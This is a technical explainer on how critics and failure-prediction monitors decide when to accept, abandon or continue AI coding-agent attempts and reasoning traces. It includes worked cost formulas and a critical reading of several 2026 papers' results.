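A critic that picks the best of eight patches has to wait until all eight exist. If it also estimates how likely each patch is to be right, a program can submit the first one with a high enough estimate and skip generating the rest. The program can also use this kind of estimate during an attempt to abandon work that will probably fail, or within a single response to end reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on an answer.

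Mistakes have different consequences in the three cases. Accepting a wrong patch gives the user a broken program, and abandoning a good attempt loses a fix. A model that stops reasoning too soon still gives an answer, but it may be worse.

### Accepting a finished attempt

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in half of its attempts, and a critic accepts 80% of the successful attempts and 30% of the failed ones. The program runs one attempt at a time and submits the first that the critic accepts. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *a* the share of successes accepted and *b* the share of failures accepted. The chance that the critic accepts any given attempt is

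$$q = pa + (1-p)b = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55$$

The success rate among accepted attempts is therefore *pa*/*q* = 0.40/0.55, or 73%, and the program needs 1/*q*, or 1.8, attempts on average. A stricter critic that accepts 60% of successes and 10% of failures would raise the success rate to 86% and the average number of attempts to 2.9.

The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard. If the agent solves half of the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is still 50%. With the first critic, accepted patches are right 96% of the time on the easy bugs but only 23% on the hard ones, which averages to 59% instead of 73%. The figure for hard bugs is so low because 90% of the attempts fail and the critic accepts 30% of those failures.

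### The OpenHands critic

OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues released a critic trained mainly on its users' sessions, which usually have no test suite to check whether the agent succeeded. They split 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declares that it has finished.

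Code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version, could be measured for 4% of the segments. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment with 24 rubric features so that the other 96% could also be used for training. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reply, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical failures. A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict both the features and success, which in the best version meant that all of the agent's code had survived.

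The features relate to success differently in benchmarks and in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts with an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In users' sessions, such attempts succeeded one percentage point more often, and agents that repeated failed actions also did slightly better.

A critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance on real sessions, with an AUROC of 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for whether the project merged the code. The best critic was trained on code survival and reached 0.69 at predicting it, while a critic trained on merges reached 0.58 at predicting merges. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from these two scores that survival is the better training signal. But the two critics were tested on different labels, and without the rubric features their scores were almost equal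 (0.65 and 0.64).

Wang and colleagues also tested the critics on SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight attempts solved 73.8% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Early stopping, which went through the attempts in random order and accepted the first that scored above 0.5, gained 17.7 points over a random pick and used 1.35 attempts on average instead of 8.

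These figures cover only the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. No critic can change the result on the other 352, so a gain of 15.9 points on the 148 is a gain of about 4.7 points over all 500. The reported 83% reduction in attempts is relative to running all eight. Picking one of the eight at random succeeds as often as making a single attempt, and early stopping uses 35% more attempts than that.

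Part of the gain may come from the critics recognizing which model made an attempt. The table shows how far each critic beat a random pick when choosing among one model's attempts and among both models' attempts.

| Critic's training | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Code survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| All code survived, plus rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
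| At least half survived, plus rubrics | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |

The critic in the last row barely helped when choosing among attempts from either model alone, but it gained 14.2 points on the mixed pool. Having more candidates doesn't explain this, since the best critic already gained 14.8 points when choosing among four attempts from the mixed pool. If one model solved more of these tasks, a critic could do well by preferring that model's attempts. Wang and colleagues did not compare the critic with a rule that does this.

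### A poor ranking with a good stopping result

When the critic trained on benchmark attempts picked one of eight attempts, it scored 45.6%, which is worse than chance. With early stopping, the same critic scored 70.8%, which is 12.9 points above chance, and used 5.12 attempts on average.

The two methods can choose different patches from the same scores. Suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the one scoring 0.9 is wrong. Picking the highest score gives the wrong patch, while going through the attempts in random order and taking the first that scores above 0.5 gives a correct one two times in three.

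This is probably not the whole explanation. If at least one of eight attempts passes the threshold, a program that checks them in random order finds one after an average of at most 4.5 attempts. An overall average of 5.12 therefore means that at least 18% of the tasks had no attempt above the threshold. The paper does not specify what the program submits for those tasks.

If early stopping submitted the highest-scoring attempt when none passed the threshold, it would give the same result as best-of-8 on those tasks, and also on tasks with exactly one attempt above the threshold. The entire 25-point difference would then have to come from the remaining tasks, at most 58% of the total. On those, the top-scoring attempt's success rate would have to be about 44 points lower than that of a randomly chosen accepted attempt. That seems unlikely, so the treatment of tasks without an accepted attempt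 probably contributed much of the gain. For example, leaving them out of the average could remove many of the hardest tasks.

The best critic used so few attempts that at most 5% of its tasks can have ended this way. But its gain of 17.7 points is surprisingly large. By the formula above, an average of 1.35 attempts and a success rate of 75.6% would mean that it accepted 97% of successes and 43% of failures. A critic that good would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.77, but this one had 0.62 on the same tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain some of the mismatch. Every critic in the comparison gained at least 12.8 points from early stopping, including three that did worse than chance at picking from eight attempts, so the best critic's gain may overstate what it contributed.

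The critic helped less in choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a coding model on the segments that the critic scored highest, and the model's success rate rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks. Training on segments whose code had fully survived raised the rate to 50.4%.

The critic takes about a second to score a segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3 to label it, so it is fast enough for live use. OpenHands has an optional setting that sends the agent back to improve its work when the score is below 60%, for up to three rounds by default. The SWE-bench test used separate attempts, so it doesn't measure how well such revision works.

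### When is a running attempt worth finishing?

A low chance of success is not always a reason to stop, because the compute already spent is gone either way. Suppose a fresh attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds with probability $p_0$, and tests show reliably whether it worked. Starting afresh until the bug is fixed costs $1/p_0$ on average. Finishing the present attempt costs the remaining amount *c*, and if it fails, the program still has to start afresh. Finishing is cheaper if

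$$c + (1-p)\frac{1}{p_0} < \frac{1}{p_0}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > c\,p_0$$

where *p* is the present attempt's chance of success. With $p_0$ = 0.5, an attempt that is halfway through is worth finishing if its chance is above 25%. With a tenth of the work left, 5% is enough. A fixed threshold therefore abandons too many attempts near the end, or too few near the start. This rule needs a calibrated probability, and the estimate must allow for later recovery, which Zhu and colleagues found to be the main thing outcome training improves.

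### A limit on false alarms

A developer without calibrated probabilities can still limit how many good attempts the program abandons, but repeated checking makes this harder. If each of twenty checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the program would stop 64% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The Critic Experience Bank improves calibration at each step, but that does not solve this problem.

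Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, treat the decision as a statistical test that remains valid however often the program looks. They assume that the attempt will succeed and collect evidence against this assumption from the critic's scores. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a sequence of scores among successful attempts and $p_0$ its probability among failed ones (here a distribution, not a success rate). The evidence after *t* steps is

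$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p_0(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}{p_1(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}$$

Each factor measures how much more common the latest score is in failed attempts than in successful ones, given the earlier scores. Suppose the agent working on the software bug gets three low scores in a row, with factors of 2, 2.5 and 4.2. The evidence is the running product of these factors, so it grows from 2 to 5 to 21. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the program stops the attempt after the third score.

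The threshold works because the evidence does not grow on average when the attempt is going to succeed. The scores then follow $p_1$, so the average of the next factor is

$$\sum_{s} p_1(s)\,\frac{p_0(s)}{p_1(s)} = \sum_{s} p_0(s) = 1$$

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the average final amount still can't exceed 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any number of steps.

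When the evidence ratio reaches 21, an attempt's chance of success depends on how often the agent usually succeeds. The chance is 4.5% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 30% for one that succeeds 90% of the time, so a ratio of 21 does not mean that the attempt is 95% certain to fail. The limit controls the share of good attempts that the program stops, but many of its stops can still be mistakes if most attempts are good.

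In practice, nobody knows $p_0$ and $p_1$. Sadhuka and colleagues fit a simple classifier at each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far, then convert that estimate into a ratio with Bayes' rule. Because the ratio is estimated, a threshold of 20 is no longer guaranteed to be safe, so they set the threshold using a separate set of successful attempts. They record the highest ratio each attempt reached and choose a threshold that few of the attempts would have crossed. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful attempts just to set the threshold. With exactly 116, the threshold equals the highest ratio that any of them reached.

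The guarantee assumes that future successful attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It can fail with a new agent, a new critic or harder tasks. It also holds only on average over all tasks, so false alarms may be concentrated on one kind of task.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The table shows results for HotpotQA at a very loose limit of 40%.

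| Stopping rule | Good attempts stopped | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold set on past successes | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold set on past successes | 31% | 78% |

The second and fourth rules stay within the limit, and the fourth catches more than twice as many failures as the second. The third uses a randomized version of the theoretical threshold and narrowly exceeds the limit because its ratios are estimates.

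On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. It therefore used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer.

### Continuing only the most promising attempts

A program that runs several attempts to fix one bug can compare them before any has finished, and a good ranking is enough for this. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this task early terminal reward prediction.

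In Contextual Early Reward (CER), a language model judge reads a group of unfinished attempts and writes weighted criteria suited to the bug and the stage of the work. The judge is also given lessons from similar past tasks, such as which evidence misled it. It scores every attempt against the criteria, and the agent continues from the best ones. The program stops extending an attempt if its latest steps have lowered its score. At the end, the agent finishes only the attempt with the best score.

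The table compares CER on SWE-bench Verified with methods that wait for eight finished attempts. Tokens are millions per task and include the judge.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random attempt | 58.6% | 3.2 | 64.5% | 0.6 |
| Best rival, finished attempts | 63.4% | 26.0 | 69.4% | 5.4 |
| CER, first 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0 | 68.6% | 1.9 |
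| CER, first 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1 | 71.4% | 5.0 |
| Perfect choice from eight | 76.2% | 25.2 | 78.6% | 5.1 |

With Nemotron, CER beat its best rival by judging the first 20 steps. It used 84.7% fewer tokens than that rival and only about a quarter more than a single attempt. With Qwen, CER needed 40 steps to beat its best rival and used 25.8% fewer tokens. This was about six times as many tokens as a single attempt, for a gain of 5.7 points.

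Yao and colleagues think early judging works because agents often correct small errors but rarely give up a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. The results also depend on the lessons. On 100 tasks, lessons from Qwen's attempts improved Nemotron's results by one or two points, while lessons from Nemotron's attempts lowered Qwen's by five to seven. Most lessons came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so they may include knowledge of the same repositories.

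Using criteria suited to each task seems important. A language model that judged attempts with OpenHands' fixed rubric features, without the trained critic, did no better than a random pick with either model.

### Training on unfinished attempts

Yao and colleagues also used early scores to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They stopped each attempt after 40 steps and computed its advantage as its score minus its group's average. They ran no tests during training, but GPT-5.6 Sol had written the scoring criteria beforehand by comparing earlier attempts whose test results were available to it.

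| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full attempts, test results | 49.7% |
| First 40 steps, test results | 49.8% |
| First 40 steps, early scores | 51.6% |

The last method used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on full attempts, not counting the tokens used for the earlier attempts and for writing the criteria. The 1.9-point lead is uncertain because the published error ranges cover only variation across repeated tests, not across training runs.

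When two attempts at a task had different test results, the early scores ranked the successful one higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores could still help because they provided a signal more often. Training on full attempts discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt had the same outcome, while the judge left only 9.9% unranked. Some of the disagreement between scores and test results may be legitimate, since a good start can lead to a failed attempt.

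### Ending the reasoning within one response

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's confidence changes as it reasons. Whenever the model writes "Wait", a program prompts it for an immediate answer and records the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence $c_i$. The model then resumes reasoning from where it was interrupted.

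On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model usually reached high confidence early in correct attempts. In wrong attempts, its confidence fluctuated before eventually rising, and it wrote more than twice as much. High confidence late in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends the reasoning in either of two cases. One is high confidence, with a threshold that starts at 0.90 and soon rises to 0.95. The other is a long record of instability. The program counts a check as unstable if

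$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is what the next confidence would be if the latest change continued. The instability score after check *k* adds up the unstable checks, with more weight on early ones:

$$D_k = \sum_{i \le k,\ \text{unstable}} \left[\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1\right]$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens written by check *i*. Suppose a model checks its answer after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, with confidences of 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. Leaving aside the first check, the second and fourth are unstable. They contribute 1.69 and 1, for a score of 2.69. If this exceeds the limit for the type of task, the model has to answer.

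The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics and science questions. Tokens include those spent on the trial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% → 76.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% → 78.1% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% → 63.3% | 22% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% → 71.3% | 19% |

The largest token saving came with the largest drop in accuracy, mostly because Qwen3-14B fell from 65.2% to 54.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Much of the saving comes from the confidence threshold. An earlier method that uses only such a threshold saved 38% of Qwen3-14B's tokens and reached 79.6% accuracy.

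Hosseini and colleagues tested single answers, not agents. An agent's response often ends in a search or an edit instead of an answer, so a program would need a different way to measure confidence in the response.

### Compute saved and good attempts lost

Whether abandoning attempts pays depends on three quantities, which Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, combine in one formula. Let *g* be the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successful attempts lost. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

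$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r}$$

which is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the agent's cost and stopped 4.3% of the successful attempts. But the monitoring cost 44.9% as much as the attempts themselves. The factor is (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/0.957 = 1.35, so each solved task became 35% more expensive, although Opus had the highest AUROC of any monitor in the study.

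Liang and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to predict failure from an attempt's last three steps. Each check costs about $0.0002. They used past successful attempts to set a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of successful attempts, then tested it on attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped 1.0% of successful attempts but only 5% of failed ones. The threshold did not transfer to SWE-bench Pro, where it stopped 27.8% of successful attempts. Successful attempts are longer on that benchmark, which gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and its scores may also have shifted.

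A much smaller monitor can also work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained one with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on attempts by Qwen3.6-27B. The monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens at a false-alarm target of 5%, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps.

Monitors that read an agent's activations may detect failure sooner, but they need access to the model's internals. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that stopping early with such a monitor cut generated tokens by 45.0% in TextCraft, when the target was to keep 95% of successful attempts.

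The table shows the formula applied to these results and to the mathematics results above. Only the figures for StopLoss and CoDE-Stop include the overhead of monitoring.

| Method and test | Successes lost | Compute saved | Fall in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, MATH | 14% | 16% | 2% |
| StopLoss, SWE-bench Verified | 1% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| StopLoss, SWE-bench Pro | 28% | 45% | 24% |
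| FailFast, 5% target | 5% | 20% | 16% |
| FailFast, 25% target | 24% | 49% | 33% |
| Internal activations, TextCraft | 5% (target) | 45% | 42% |
| CoDE-Stop, Qwen3-14B | 6% | 43% | 39% |

Stopping early can reduce the compute used per solved task while also solving far fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss reduced the number of solved tasks from 144 to 104. That may be acceptable when collecting training data, but not for a user who needs those 40 bugs fixed. The small compute saving on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain because most of it comes from a few long failed runs.

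An agent can sometimes judge whether it is likely to succeed. *BAGEN* (2026) stops an attempt when the agent predicts that it can't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved almost no tokens on short search tasks, which usually ended before the agent made that prediction.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) also stops attempts that a critic expects to succeed. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of attempts on customer-service tasks and saved 20% of the steps, but only 84% of its predictions were right. Stopping a promising attempt makes sense only when the developer just needs to know whether the agent would succeed, for example to compare two agents, because a user still needs the agent to finish the work.

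Restarting abandoned attempts can recover some of the lost successes. With FailFast's 25% target, the monitor stopped 39 of every 100 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, of which about 16 would have succeeded and 23 would have failed. When the agent restarted from scratch, it succeeded on 4.6 of the would-be failures but failed on 4.4 of the would-be successes. The overall success rate hardly changed (66.6% to 66.8%), and the agent used 18% more tokens than in a single attempt without stopping. When the agent could inspect and reuse the edits from the abandoned attempt, it succeeded on 6.6 of the would-be failures and failed on only 1.4 of the would-be successes. This raised the success rate to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens.
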